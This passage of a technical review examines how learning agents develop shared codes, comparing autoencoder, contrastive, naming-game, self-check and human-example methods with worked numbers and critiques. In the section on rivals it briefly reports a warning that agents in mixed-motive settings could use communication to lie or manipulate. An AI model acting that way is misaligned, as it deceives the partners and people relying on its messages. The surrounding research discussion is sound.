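Lin and colleagues describe the result as a "grounded common language", but concede that agents "need not use the same symbols to mean the same things". Each agent trains its own autoencoder from its own random starting weights, and the reconstruction loss is the same for equivalent codes. If a speaker flips one of its ten bits in every message and its decoder flips it back, the loss doesn't change. The same is true of reordering the bits. Flips and reorderings alone turn any code into 2¹⁰ × 10!, or about 3.7 billion, codes that reconstruct the features equally well.

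The listener can handle this because it receives the senders' messages side by side and can learn to read each one differently. In FindGoal, each agent has two codes to learn, which makes six speaker-listener pairs. A team of ten would have ninety pairs, and a newcomer would have to learn nine codes while its nine partners learned the newcomer's code.

The agents learn to make messages in the same way, with a shared environment, architecture and training objective, and each can rely on the others' messages to vary with what they see. This may be enough to make their codes somewhat alike. Lo and colleagues gave all agents in a team the same observations and measured how similar their messages were, on a scale where 1 means identical in direction. Across three tasks, autoencoder agents scored between 0.80 and 0.89, and agents that learned through error signals passed between them scored between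 0.50 and 0.69. Lo and colleagues still concluded that the autoencoder agents had formed several protocols, because their own method, which trains agents to send similar messages in similar situations, scored between 0.92 and 0.98.

The autoencoder agents' similarity scores are less impressive than they look. Each message in this experiment was a list of four numbers between 0 and 1, and two unrelated lists drawn evenly from that range have a similarity of nearly 0.8 on average. As a better test, Lo and colleagues formed FindGoal teams from autoencoder agents that had trained in separate runs. These teams' games lasted about 480 steps on average, out of a maximum of 512. Teams trained by the other methods did about as badly.

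Agents from different training runs may fail to cooperate because they move differently, as well as because they use different codes. *Towards Language-Augmented Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Toquebiau, Jun and colleagues, 2025) mixed such agents in a game of catching prey and included teams that exchanged no messages. Mixing hardly affected the silent teams, but it clearly hurt teams whose messages came from an autoencoder. This suggests that the different codes are a main cause, although the silent teams may also have been less coordinated before mixing.

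Methods that align the agents' codes also seem to do better at the original tasks. In a FindGoal benchmark in *SCALE-COMM* (Abouelyazid and Hammad, 2026), agents took about 215 steps with the autoencoder method, 175 with Lo and colleagues' method, and 120 with Abouelyazid and Hammad's own. However, Abouelyazid and Hammad write that their agents pass no explicit messages while they act, so some of the advantage may come from better internal representations rather than better communication.

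### Reporting an observation and choosing what to say

Lin and colleagues' agents report whatever they see, a limitation the researchers acknowledge. Each agent tries to preserve as much of its observation as the message can hold, without considering what would change its partner's decision. A long enough message will include the information relevant to that decision anyway, but a short one may leave it out entirely.

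In an invented example, a speaker's view has two features: the colour of a wall, coded as 3 or −3, and which of two doors is open, coded as 1 or −1. All four combinations are equally likely, and the speaker can send one bit.

| What the bit conveys | Reconstruction error | Success of a listener who must pick the open door |
|---|---|---|
| The colour of the wall | 1 | 50% |
| Which door is open | 9 | 100% |

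If the bit gives the colour, the decoder recovers the colour exactly and its best guess for the door is 0, so the squared error is 1. If the bit gives the door, the decoder has to guess the colour, and the error is 9. Reconstruction training therefore favours sending the colour, even though it is useless. The speaker needs two bits before it is certain to mention the door. Reward could correct this through the image encoder if the speaker itself had to use the door, because the door's feature might then grow larger. Reward would not correct it for a fact that only the partner needs.

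Chauhan and Bera prove a general version of this point. When the channel is too narrow to carry everything, the best message depends only on how the speaker's information changes the value of the receiver's options. They solved a small family of problems exactly and found that the best code for rebuilding the speaker's observation lost 47% of the value communication could have added, and needed roughly twice as many bits to recover it. They stress that the 47% is specific to that family. Lin and colleagues' tasks probably did not expose this weakness, because 1,024 messages are enough to cover the few things that matter in a small grid.

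Toquebiau and colleagues' experiments are consistent with the theory. They taught agents to describe what they saw in a few words of a simple language, such as "North" for the position of a prey, and compared them with agents that sent autoencoder messages of two continuous numbers. The agents with the taught language did better on all five tasks while sending an average of 1.19 words. In one task, agents that broadcast their raw observations did worse than every group that used the language, which Toquebiau and colleagues attribute to the lack of compression. But people had already decided what was worth saying, because the researchers designed the language to cover only what mattered for each task.

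An observation also leaves out what an agent intends to do. *Communicating Plans, Not Percepts* (Hill, Koh and Jishnuanandh, 2025) studied two agents that had to occupy two different goals in a grid. Each agent simulated its own next three steps and compressed the imagined path into a message. On a 15 × 15 grid, these agents succeeded 96.5% of the time, while agents that learned from reward to send a single bit succeeded 12.2% of the time. Chauhan and Bera object that the two channels had different capacities, since the plan messages used eight symbols from a vocabulary of eight and could carry 24 bits. But capacity cannot be the whole explanation, because almost every version of the reward-trained agents with longer messages or larger vocabularies succeeded at most 1% of the time. The experiment has no group that sent compressed observations, so it does not show how much better plans are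 than observations.

### Agents that perceive differently

Lin and colleagues also assume that all agents have the same architecture and training objective. Since each listener learns each speaker's code from experience, some differences between agents should be tolerable. Two studies from 2026 test this with other training methods.

Ochiai, Nagano and Taniguchi (2026), in *Emergent Communication between Heterogeneous Visual Agents through Decentralized Learning*, gave two agents separate vision networks that stayed fixed. The agents saw differently cropped versions of the same photograph. One agent proposed a string of symbols, and the other, the listener, compared how well that string and its own string fitted what it saw. If the proposal fitted at least as well, the listener adopted it. If it fitted half as well, the listener adopted it half the time. Neither agent received a reward for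 success.

The agents still developed shared strings when their vision networks differed, but every measure of agreement between them fell as the networks became less alike. With two sizes of the same network, the agents shared fewer strings, though each string remained about as specific. With two networks trained by different methods, the strings were fewer and vaguer, and they matched one agent's way of grouping images better than the other's. A code may therefore be grounded in both agents' perception, but more strongly in one's than the other's.

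*Learning to Communicate Across Modalities* (Pitzer and Mihai, 2026) paired a speaker that heard sounds with a listener that saw pictures. If the speaker heard a dog bark, the listener had to pick the picture of a dog. With 50-bit messages, these pairs were right 85% of the time, compared with 87% for pairs in which both agents heard sounds. With five-bit messages, the figures were 70% and 87%. The messages remained tied to the speaker's own senses, since they varied with the pitch of the sound even though the listener could not perceive pitch and needed only the category.

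Pitzer and Mihai then gave a trained speaker a new partner that heard sounds. Accuracy with the new partner began at 9.2%, no better than guessing, and reached 75.4% after 15 rounds of further training, while accuracy with the original partner fell from 82.5% to 77.7%. After 100 rounds, accuracy was 84.2% with the new partner and 71.2% with the original one. A speaker can thus learn a new partner's code, but doing so can weaken the code it already shares with another partner.

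### Rivals and human concepts

All three of Lin and colleagues' tasks are fully cooperative, as are the later reward-based experiments described here. An agent with rivals would have reason to stop reporting everything it sees, because its messages would inform them too. Lin and colleagues warn that in settings that mix cooperation and competition, agents could use better communication to lie or manipulate. Reconstruction training does not reward lying, but it also does not protect a listener from a partner trained differently.

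A speaker learns to rebuild its own features, which need not match any human concept. With only 1,024 messages, it has to use the same message for many views, so it groups views with similar features. In RedBlueDoors, one group matched "the red door is open", but a grid world with two doors contains little else to group by. Photographs with similar features might instead share a colour or texture.

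Even in a grid, a message about the speaker's view may leave out the fact that a person would want to know. Lo and colleagues trained a small network to predict from a message which of five regions contained the goal, using only messages that agents sent while they could see the goal. The network was right 76% of the time for autoencoder agents, 78% for agents trained by reward with an extra term for listening, and 91% for Lo and colleagues' own method, compared with 20% for guessing. An autoencoder agent sees the goal relative to itself and learns to preserve that view, so its message can show that the goal is two squares to the left without showing where that is on the map.

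## How can agents come to use the same code?

Lin and colleagues' autoencoder trains each agent to send informative messages, but not to send the same message as a partner that sees the same thing. Researchers have tried three ways to make agents' codes agree: training agents to send similar messages at similar moments, letting a listener decide whether to adopt a partner's name for an object, and having a speaker check how it would interpret each message itself.

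### Pulling together messages from the same moment

Agents in the same game see different parts of one situation, so their messages are partial descriptions of the same thing. *Learning to Ground Decentralized Multi-Agent Communication with Contrastive Learning* (Lo and Sengupta, 2022) uses this fact to align the agents' codes. In image recognition, contrastive learning trains a network to represent two altered copies of a photograph similarly and different photographs differently. Lo and Sengupta apply the method to messages, training agents so that messages from the same episode (one game from start to finish) are alike and messages from different episodes differ. Lo and colleagues later narrowed the rule so that two messages count as a match only if agents sent them within five time steps of each other.

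The loss for a set of messages is

$$L_{\text{con}} = \sum_{m} \frac{-1}{|H(m)|}\sum_{h\in H(m)} \log\frac{\exp(m\cdot h/\eta)}{\sum_{k\in K(m)}\exp(m\cdot k/\eta)}$$

Here $H(m)$ contains the messages that match $m$, $|H(m)|$ is their number, and $K(m)$ contains every message in the batch except $m$. The product $m\cdot h$ measures how similar two messages are, with a maximum of 1, and $\eta$ is a constant set to 0.1.

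Suppose a message has one match, with similarity 0.9, and one non-match, with similarity 0.5. The fraction is $e^{9}/(e^{9}+e^{5}) = 0.982$, and the loss is 0.02. If the similarities were swapped, the fraction would be 0.018 and the loss 4.02, so training would move the message towards its match.

Each agent computes the loss from messages it has sent and received, and uses that loss to train only the part of its network that writes messages. It uses reward to train the part that chooses actions. No error signal passes between agents, and the method needs no decoder.

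Lo and colleagues' contrastive agents did better than autoencoder agents on all three tasks. The gain was largest in FindGoal, which the researchers made harder by shrinking each agent's view to 3 × 3 squares. It was small at a simulated traffic junction, where cars without a channel already did well. In the third task, four agents that could not see each other had to surround two moving prey. The contrastive agents caught both prey in 40 of 60 test games, the autoencoder agents in 31 and agents without a channel in 29. Each method's 60 games came from only six training runs, so some of the gap may be luck.

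Lo and Sengupta also grouped the messages from seven games by similarity, and found fewer and tighter groups than with the autoencoder. This is weak evidence of a shared language, because a loss that pulls together all the messages of an episode would produce tight groups regardless of what they conveyed. Lo and colleagues' later check is more convincing, because they looked at what the agents saw when they sent the messages in each group. Agents sent one group of messages when the goal was visible and another when a fellow agent was visible, and messages from different agents in different episodes fell into the same group.

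The contrastive loss favours facts that hold throughout an episode, such as the position of the goal, over facts that change from one moment to the next. Lo and colleagues' results fit this. A one-layer network reading the messages located the goal 79% of the time from contrastive messages and 48% from autoencoder messages. But it correctly identified whether the sender saw the goal only 88% of the time from contrastive messages, against 96% from autoencoder messages. An agent may see the goal at one step and lose sight of it two steps later, and the loss trains it to send similar messages at both steps.

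The agreement also holds only among agents trained together. When Lo and colleagues combined contrastive agents from separate training runs, the new teams needed about 469 of the 512 available steps in FindGoal, hardly better than the autoencoder's 480. The contrastive loss depends only on how similar messages are to one another, so it would not change if every agent in a team reordered the numbers in its messages in the same way. Nothing therefore leads two separate teams to the same order.

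### Accepting or rejecting a partner's name

Contrastive agents still need a game with a reward to learn how to act on messages. Taniguchi, Yoshida and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Communication through Metropolis-Hastings Naming Game with Deep Generative Models*, define a game without any reward. Two agents look at the same object from different angles, and each knows that the other is looking at it, which psychologists call joint attention. They argue that this resembles how infants learn words more closely than a game of pointing and being corrected does. A round has four steps.

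1. Each agent turns its view of the object into an internal representation.
2. The speaker draws a name at random, and is more likely to draw names that fit its own representation well.
3. The listener compares the proposed name with the one it currently uses, and accepts or rejects it.
4. After going through all the objects, the listener updates its categories, and the agents swap roles.

The listener accepts with probability

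$$r = \min\left(1, \frac{P(z\mid w_{\text{new}})}{P(z\mid w_{\text{old}})}\right)$$

where $z$ is the listener's representation of the object, $w_{\text{new}}$ the proposed name and $w_{\text{old}}$ its current name. $P(z\mid w)$ is high if $z$ is typical of the things the listener calls $w$. Ochiai and colleagues' agents with unlike vision networks followed the same kind of rule.

In an invented example, two names compete for one object.

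| Name | Fit to the speaker's view | Fit to the listener's view | Product | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "ka" | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.12 | 37.5% |
| "mo" | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.20 | 62.5% |

A listener that uses "ka" and hears "mo" always accepts, because 0.5 is larger than 0.2. A listener that uses "mo" and hears "ka" accepts with probability 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. The speaker proposes "mo" 40% of the time and "ka" 60% of the time, so in any round a listener that uses "ka" switches with probability 0.4, and a listener that uses "mo" switches back with probability 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The switches in the two directions balance when the listener uses "ka" 37.5% of the time and "mo" 62.5% of the time, which are the shares in the last column. An observer who could see inside both agents would get the same shares by multiplying their evidence. A listener that accepted every proposal would copy the speaker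 and use "ka" 60% of the time.

Taniguchi and colleagues prove in general that the game is a case of the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm, a standard procedure for drawing samples from a probability distribution that is hard to calculate directly. Here the distribution is the one that a single observer would infer from both agents' views. The proof assumes that the agents draw their representations and categories from exactly the right distributions, but the neural networks in the experiments only approximate those distributions.

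In the experiments, one agent saw upright images and the other saw the same images rotated. One image set contained 10,000 handwritten digits, and the other 2,350 photographs of ten kinds of fruit and vegetable. Taniguchi and colleagues scored how well each agent's names matched the true classes and how closely the two agents agreed on names. Both scores are 1 for a perfect result and about 0 for chance.

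| Condition | Digits: match with true classes (agent A, agent B) | Digits: agreement | Fruit: match with true classes (agent A, agent B) | Fruit: agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No communication | 0.65, 0.68 | 0.04 | 0.64, 0.65 | −0.08 |
| Listener accepts every name | 0.68, 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.52, 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Listener follows the acceptance rule | 0.78, 0.78 | 0.91 | 0.76, 0.77 | 0.92 |
| One program sees inside both agents | 0.81 | – | 0.74 | – |

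With the acceptance rule, the agents came close to the program that had access to both agents. Listeners that accepted every name also came to agree largely with their partners, but on the fruit photographs their categories were worse than those of agents that never communicated, because they had adopted their partners' mistakes. The experiments made it somewhat easier for the agents to match human categories by allowing exactly ten names for ten classes.

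### Collective predictive coding

Predictive coding is the theory that the brain constantly predicts what it will sense and adjusts its internal model when the predictions fail. In their collective predictive coding hypothesis, Taniguchi and colleagues suggest that societies do something similar through language. On their account, people propose names and accept or reject other people's, and the names that stay in use summarise what many people have perceived.

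*Generative Emergent Communication* (Taniguchi, Ueda and colleagues, 2025) builds a wider framework on the hypothesis. The mathematics rests on the earlier theorem about the naming game, which covers two agents and single names. The paper also derives a way for agents with rewards to cooperate. If the probability that an action is the best one grows exponentially with its reward, choosing actions becomes a problem of inference. The agents can then alternate between planning their own actions given a message and agreeing on a message through the naming game. The derivation assumes that each agent can estimate the group's reward from its own state and action alone, and the paper does not test the method in an experiment.

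They claim that if human language arose through collective predictive coding, then each sentence is a sample from what a society would infer from all its members' observations and actions. A large language model, a program that learns to predict text, would then be a "collective world model" because it learns the distribution of these sentences. This would explain how it can know about colours or places it has never perceived.

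Taniguchi and colleagues call it "an open question" whether people carry out this kind of inference, though they cite an experiment in which the acceptance rule predicted how often people accepted a partner's names. In *Beyond Individuals*, Taniguchi (2025) calls the view of language as a collectively formed representation "a hypothetical idea". The step from names to whole text collections seems weak to me in only one relevant respect: people also write fiction, advertisements and lies, none of which are reports on an object that writer and reader are both looking at.

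### Testing a message on oneself

Kondylidis and colleagues' agents could win every round even though one used "ba" for red and the other used it for green. An agent that checked how it would read its own messages would avoid this, because it would not send "ba" for red if it read "ba" as green.

Choi, Lazaridou and de Freitas (2018), in *Compositional Obverter Communication Learning From Raw Visual Input*, trained agents in this way, with a method called the obverter. The speaker sends the message that it would itself understand best:

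$$m^* = \arg\max_m P_{\text{own}}(\text{target}\mid m)$$

Suppose the speaker sees a red cube, and its own listening network gives a probability of 0.8 that "ab" describes the cube and 0.3 that "ba" does, so it sends "ab". If a partner's messages later teach it to read "ba" as a red cube, it will start to send "ba" too, so learning to listen also changes how it speaks. Choi and colleagues' agents learned from the raw pixels of images that varied in colour and shape. Under suitable environmental pressure, their messages became partly compositional, meaning that parts of a message stood for parts of what it described.

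Samiei and Soleymani Baghshah (2025), in *VQEL*, take the idea further and have an agent play a whole referential game with itself before it meets a partner. For each position in a message, the agent's network produces a list of numbers $z$ and replaces it with the nearest of ten stored lists, called its codebook. The position of the stored list $e$ in the codebook is the symbol. If $z$ is (0.9, 0.2) and the codebook contains (1, 0) and (0, 1), the squared distances are 0.05 and 1.45, so the agent uses symbol 1. Its own listening network then reads the stored lists and tries to pick the target from the candidates. Training lowers

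$$L_{\text{self}} = -\log P_{\text{own}}(\text{target}\mid m) + \beta\lVert z-e\rVert^2$$

where the last term, weighted by $\beta$, keeps the network's output close to the codebook. One agent holds both ends of the channel, so a straight-through estimate can carry the error signal around the whole loop without passing it between agents. The agent then plays with a partner and sends only the symbols. The partner learns from its own errors, and REINFORCE adjusts the speaker.

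Samiei and Soleymani Baghshah tested the agents on invented objects with four attributes, images of coloured shapes, simple black-and-white shapes and photographs of faces. The listener had to use a four-symbol message to find the target among 100 candidates.

| Training | Invented objects | Coloured shapes | Black-and-white shapes | Faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE with a partner | 51% | 86% | 88% | 93% |
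| Gumbel-softmax with a partner | 78% | 82% | 81% | 90% |
| Codebook, partner only | 28% | 88% | 88% | 87% |
| Codebook, speaker plays alone first | 86% | 91% | 93% | 91% |
| Codebook, both agents play alone first | 90% | 91% | 92% | 94% |

Playing alone first made a large difference for the invented objects and a difference of a few points elsewhere. The invented objects have no gradual similarities for the agents to exploit, and learning from a partner's reward alone often failed. Most of the agreement came from the listener learning the speaker's private code. When Samiei and Soleymani Baghshah froze the speaker after it had played alone, a new listener still reached 85% on the invented objects. Playing alone first did not help agents trained with Gumbel-softmax, so the codebook matters too. The experiments paired one speaker with one listener, so they don't show how a larger group would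 settle on one of many private codes.

In *Towards Test-Time Adaptation for Emergent Language under Complexity Shifts*, Samiei, Jamalkhah and Soleymani Baghshah (2026) kept the self-check running after training. They tested agents on harder cases than the agents had trained on, such as images with two digits instead of one, or sets of candidate photographs that all belonged to the same class. Before sending a message, the speaker tried it on its own listening network and adjusted the part of its network that writes messages, repeating this up to 300 times. Accuracy rose from 48% to 59% on two-digit images and from 44% to 71% on the photographs. Part of the gain came from letting the speaker see the wrong candidates it had to rule out. A version that adapted to the test images as a whole, rather than to the candidates in each game, reached 57% and 69%.

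The self-check helps only while the speaker and the partner read messages alike. Accuracy fell when the speaker made too many adjustments, because it was adapting to its own listening network, which differed slightly from the partner's. Letting the speaker adjust its listening network as well made the results unstable or much worse. Adapting to each game also took about 44 milliseconds per two-digit image, nearly 300 times as long as sending a message without the check.

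### Adding English to the agreement

None of these methods leads agents towards words that people know. Du, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Efficient and Interpretable Multi-Agent Communication*, combine contrastive learning with an autoencoder and with examples of English. They argue that agents face a "fundamental trilemma" among doing the task well, sending few bits and being understandable to people. Their agents minimise

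$$L = L_{\text{policy}} + \lambda_A L_{\text{align}} + \lambda_R L_{\text{recon}} + \lambda_C L_{\text{con}}$$

The terms reward success in the task, similarity to English, accurate reconstruction of the speaker's features, and similarity between agents' messages at nearby moments. The weights $\lambda$ set their relative importance. To collect English messages, Du and colleagues had agents run by GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, play text versions of the same games and talk to each other. When a trained agent meets a situation found in these recordings, the alignment term is 1 minus the similarity between its message and GPT-4's, after a network has converted both into lists of 256 numbers.

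In one task, three agents search a grid for a stationary prey that they can see only from its square. In another, three agents with different tools defuse bombs in five rooms. LangGround, an earlier method, also aligns messages with English but does not compress them.

| Method | Bits per message | Steps to catch the prey | Steps to defuse the bombs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | 32 | 8.7 | 14.9 |
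| Autoencoder alone | 24 | 10.6 | 19.4 |
| LangGround | 8,192 | 10.8 | 19.1 |
| No messages | 0 | 19.8 | 38.3 |

Du and colleagues' agents finished fastest, but the autoencoder agents sent slightly fewer bits per completed task (466 against 477 for the bombs). These figures come from Du and colleagues themselves, and they contradict their claim that their agents communicated less in total than those using any other method.

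The evidence for a trilemma is thin. Du and colleagues compared fixed weights with a schedule that gradually raised the weight on reconstruction, and reported that agents trained with the schedule learned a more compressed but slightly less interpretable code. But each message was 32 bits long in both cases, and the total fell from 308 to 279 bits only because the agents finished sooner, in 8.7 steps instead of 9.6. Speed and economy therefore improved together. BLEU, a score from 0 to 1 for overlap with reference wording, fell from 0.65 to 0.62, which is within the variation between runs. Doubling the weight on English from 0.5 to 1 also had mixed effects, slowing the search for the prey from 9.6 to 10.2 steps but speeding up the bomb task from 21.6 to 20.9.

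"Interpretable" also has a narrow meaning here. Du and colleagues translate a message by finding the most similar phrase in GPT-4's recordings. No people took part in the tests; GPT-4 played the human in mixed teams. Those teams took 14.2 steps to catch the prey, fewer than mixed teams with LangGround agents (15.5) but more than teams of only GPT-4 agents (11.5) or only Du and colleagues' agents (7.6). The agents' English also generalized poorly beyond the recorded examples. When the recordings covered a quarter of the possible situations instead of all of them, the similarity to GPT-4's messages dropped from 0.83 to 0.25.

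### Agreement without the world

Two agents that always send the same symbol agree perfectly but convey nothing. Bouchacourt and Baroni's agents were a less obvious case, since their representations matched each other far better than they matched the images. Agreement therefore needs another constraint to tie messages to the world, and methods differ in the constraint they add.

The contrastive loss rules out a constant message, because messages from different episodes must differ, but it still allows useless messages. If the wall colour changed between episodes and every agent could see it, messages about the colour would satisfy the loss as well as messages about the goal.

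In the naming game, a name has to fit representations that each agent learned by reconstructing its own images, so the names depend on what both agents see. This works only if both are looking at the same object. Otherwise the listener judges the name against the wrong object, and the rule does not check for this. *From joint attention to shared symbols* (November 2026) focuses on this condition and derives how a common object links the private perceptions of two agents. In its toy experiment, agents that agreed more on words also recovered the true categories better and had lower free energy, a measure of how badly a model accounts for what it observes, with a penalty for complexity.

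A speaker that tests its messages on itself must be able to recover the target from them, which rules out empty messages. But in Samiei and Soleymani Baghshah's games the speaker and listener receive the same image, so a message that identified the image only by its low-level detail would pass the test, as it could in Mihai and Hare's games. Samiei and Soleymani Baghshah's agents scored 91% on coloured shapes whose combinations of colour and shape were missing from training. That makes memorisation unlikely, but messages based on low-level detail could also work on new combinations.

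Du and colleagues' agents have English examples as an outside check. Without the examples, the agents still caught the prey in 10.9 steps, compared with 9.1 with them, but the similarity of their messages to English fell from 0.87 to 0.06, which shows that the other terms do little to produce human meanings. The examples link the messages to the world through GPT-4's descriptions of the game, so agents that learn from a wrong description will also learn the mistake.

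## Should agents learn from human examples before they play with each other?

Du and colleagues used English examples throughout training, but some researchers had hoped to need fewer human examples. Agents would first invent a language through play, which needs no human data, and a few examples would then be enough to translate it. Ryan Lowe, Abhinav Gupta and colleagues tested this plan in *On the interaction between supervision and self-play in emergent communication* (2020) and found that the examples should come first. They use the term "supervised self-play", or S2P, for any method that combines imitation of examples with self-play.

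### Two constraints on a target language

Lowe, Gupta and colleagues start from a target language, usually a human one. They define a language as a set of allowed messages and a function $L$ that assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of an observation and a message. The agents never see this function. They get recorded examples of experts playing the game in the target language, and must later play well with such an expert on inputs that the examples do not cover.

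Supervised learning narrows the search for the target language to languages that fit the examples, and self-play narrows it to those good enough to win the game. Lowe, Gupta and colleagues compared several ways of scheduling the two.

| Schedule | What happens |
|---|---|
| Self-play first | The agents play until their success levels off, then imitate the examples |
| Examples first | The agents imitate the examples until they stop improving, then play |
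| Random mixing | A weighted coin chooses between imitation and self-play at every step |
| Alternation | After an initial period of imitation, blocks of self-play and blocks of imitation take turns |
| Alternation with a frozen speaker | The same, but the speaker's weights stay fixed after the initial period |
| Alternation with random freezing | The same, but a coin decides each time whether the speaker's weights may change |

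Random mixing is the schedule that Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni used in their AlphaGo-inspired experiment. Freezing is meant to keep the speaker's language from drifting while it plays. Agents can also do both kinds of learning in a single step. *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning* (2020), which also covers a rival method where agents repeatedly imitate freshly trained copies of themselves, gives the combined loss as

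$$L_{\text{S2P}} = L_{\text{game}} + \alpha L_{\text{examples}}$$

where $\alpha$ sets how much the examples count.

The experiments used two games. In the first, the speaker describes an object with six properties, such as colour and shape, each with ten possible values, so there are a million possible objects. The speaker sends six words from a vocabulary of 60, and the listener has to name all six values. In the target language, every value has its own word. The measure is how many examples the agents need before the listener gets 95% right on new objects.

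In the second game, the listener has to find the target among ten photographs. The target language is English, taken from the captions of two public image collections and reduced to a vocabulary of 100 words. Captions have at most 15 words, some of which fall outside the vocabulary. In both games, Lowe, Gupta and colleagues tested only the listener, so their results show how well agents understand the target language but not how well they speak it.

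### Why the examples should come first

The experiments varied how many of the examples the agents received before self-play and how many they received afterwards. Agents that received all the examples before self-play did best in both games. They needed the fewest examples in the object game and had the highest accuracy in the photograph game, where the total was fixed at 10,000.

However, agents in the object game needed 17 examples before self-play made them better than agents that only imitated. Seventeen randomly drawn examples would include about 50 of the 60 words. With fewer examples, agents have to guess much of the vocabulary during self-play, and most of their guesses will differ from the target language.

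For comparison, Lowe, Gupta and colleagues estimated that a person could learn the whole language from 14 well-chosen examples. Nine objects that share no values sort the words into ten groups of six (the tenth by elimination), and they count five more examples to tell apart the words within each group. The estimate looks too low to me. The learner has to identify five words in each group before the sixth follows by elimination, so 50 words in all, and each further example identifies at most six. That takes nine more examples, or 18 in total, unless the learner can also rely on a fixed word order.

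They give three reasons why starting with self-play works badly. First, agents that start from nothing may never leave the babbling equilibrium, whereas human examples give them a working code from the start. Second, the codes that agents invent are usually very unlike human language. Third, even an ideal invented language prepares agents poorly for learning a human one.

To show this, they skipped the invention stage and wrote 50 languages with exactly the structure of the target. Each language had one word per value, and the languages differed only in which word stood for which value and in the order of the properties. They trained one agent on all 50 languages and then on examples of the target. It needed about three times as many examples to reach 95% as an agent built from 50 pairs that had learned from examples first. In principle, an agent could have learned from the 50 languages that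 every value has its own word, and used the examples only to find out which word goes with which value. Ordinary training on examples instead corrects one word at a time.

Invented languages can still be useful as preparation in other settings. According to *ChapGTP, ILLC's Attempt at Raising a BabyLM* (2023), Yao and colleagues (2022) improved language models that had little text to learn from by first training them on messages from a referential game. Brandizzi (2023), in *Towards More Human-Like AI Communication*, describes a similar gain in machine translation, where Li and colleagues (2020) let agents play an unlabelled game before training them on translations. These results are compatible with those of Lowe, Gupta and colleagues, who compared orders of training with a fixed set of examples and a fixed target vocabulary. A language model may learn general skills from invented messages,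 such as using earlier symbols to predict later ones, and then learn the words from human text.

### Ten words and four examples

Self-play can lead agents to a code that wins, but it can't single out the one humans use. In a smaller version of the object game, with ten objects and ten words, all 3,628,800 one-to-one codes win every round if the agents have no examples. If human examples give the words for four of the objects, the agents can still pair the other six objects and words in any one-to-one way and win. That leaves 6! = 720 codes, so the four examples rule out all but one in every 5,040.

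Lowe, Gupta and colleagues tested this case. Agents that learned the four words first kept them, and through self-play they then settled on a different object for each of the other words.

But only one of the 720 codes is the target language, and self-play rewards them all equally. If the agents settle on one at random, it will match the target on average for one of the six remaining words, so they will understand about five of an expert's ten words. A listener that never played, but guessed among the six leftover objects whenever it heard an unfamiliar word, would do just as well. Agents learn from self-play that a new word probably stands for a new object, but they can't learn which object unless only one is left. In the larger game, with six properties, they can also practice using words they know in combinations that no example contains.

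Starting with self-play creates a different problem. The agents settle on one of the 3,628,800 codes, which on average matches the target language for only one word. Say the listener has learned that "a" means object 7 and "c" means object 1, but in the target language "a" means object 1. Once an example corrects "a", the listener takes both words to mean object 1, and no word leads it to object 7. If examples correct four words and leave the other six unchanged, an average of 2.4 of the ten objects have no word. Agents trained in this order did end up with several words for the same object and could no longer solve the task.

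### Why agents should keep returning to the examples

In the photograph game, training agents on examples and then only on self-play did much worse than the other schedules that started with examples. Self-play undid some of what the agents had learned, because once imitation stopped, nothing in their training kept them using English. Agents should therefore have all their examples from the start and keep training on them during self-play.

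When agents alternated between blocks of self-play and imitation, their accuracy on held-out English captions usually fell after self-play and rose after the next block of imitation, but it improved over the whole run. With either 1,000 or 10,000 examples, they did better than agents that only imitated.

Lowe, Gupta and colleagues interpret self-play as a regulariser, something that keeps a network from fitting its training examples too closely. A listener trained only on 1,000 captions may learn their quirks. Adding self-play requires the listener to succeed on pictures without captions too, so it moves towards a language that fits the captions and works in self-play, although each block of self-play temporarily pulls it away from the captions.

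Freezing the speaker's weights helped slightly, and the researchers suspect that it reduced drift. Uninterrupted self-play did poorly, but the other schedules differed little, and the researchers doubt that the same ranking would hold in other domains.

*Self-play for Data Efficient Language Acquisition* (Lovering and Pavlick, 2020), from the same year, supports that doubt because it got good results without any special schedule. Its agents could both speak and listen, but a teacher (a program that used the target language) trained them in only one of the two roles. Otherwise, each agent played with itself, which is self-play in the narrow sense. In one game, the objects had three properties with ten values each, and the vocabulary had 30 words. The other game used everyday concepts such as pelicans and forks, described by a list of 597 attributes. The listener chose among five candidates,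 so guessing would succeed 20% of the time.

The results below are for agents that the teacher trained as listeners.

| Examples from the teacher | Shapes: listening | Shapes: speaking | Concepts: listening | Concepts: speaking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 33% | 31% | 33% | 23% |
| 10 | 55% | 42% | 45% | 28% |
| 50 | 98% | 88% | 61% | 50% |
| 200 | 100% | 100% | 79% | 81% |

Self-play transferred much of what the agents had learned in one role to the other. But the table also shows the limit that appeared in the ten-word game. Ten random shapes would include only about 20 of the 30 words, while 50 would include nearly all of them, and accuracy becomes high at roughly 50 shapes. When the agents learned only whether they had won, and could not imitate the teacher's messages, no amount of self-play made up for the lack of data.

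Lovering and Pavlick also trained pairs without a teacher. The best of them won about 99% of games on the shapes in either role, but a word could refer to different things depending on which agent used it. Kondylidis and colleagues' agents had the same problem with their two meanings of "ba".

### Fifty agents and one student

Because many languages can satisfy both constraints, agents that start from different random weights learn different languages. Lowe, Gupta and colleagues trained 50 agents on the photograph game with 10,000 examples each. The agents often disagreed about the same picture, and their success varied from partner to partner and was slightly higher with the partner they had trained with.

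To use this variety, the researchers trained a single student to imitate the whole population, a procedure called distillation. The student clearly outperformed agents trained by alternation alone. Letting all 50 agents vote on each choice worked even better, but it requires running 50 networks instead of one.

They don't explain in detail why this helps, but the ten-word game suggests a reason. All 50 agents would agree on the four words in the examples, while their choices for the other six would vary among the 720 codes. A student that imitates them all would learn the four words firmly and remain unsure about the rest, instead of adopting one agent's arbitrary guesses.

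A student can also learn its population's habits without learning English. With either 1,000 or 10,000 examples per agent, the student played well with agents from its population that it had not met. But the student from the 10,000-example population did much better with an expert who used English. Success with unfamiliar agents is therefore poor evidence of success with people if those agents all learned in the same way.

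Gupta, Lanctot and Lazaridou (2021), in *Dynamic population-based meta-learning for multi-agent communication with natural language*, argue against fixed populations because agents that start with different random weights eventually adopt the same conventions if they keep training together. This is less of a concern for Lowe, Gupta and colleagues' population, whose agents differed because of separate random starts and still differed visibly after training.

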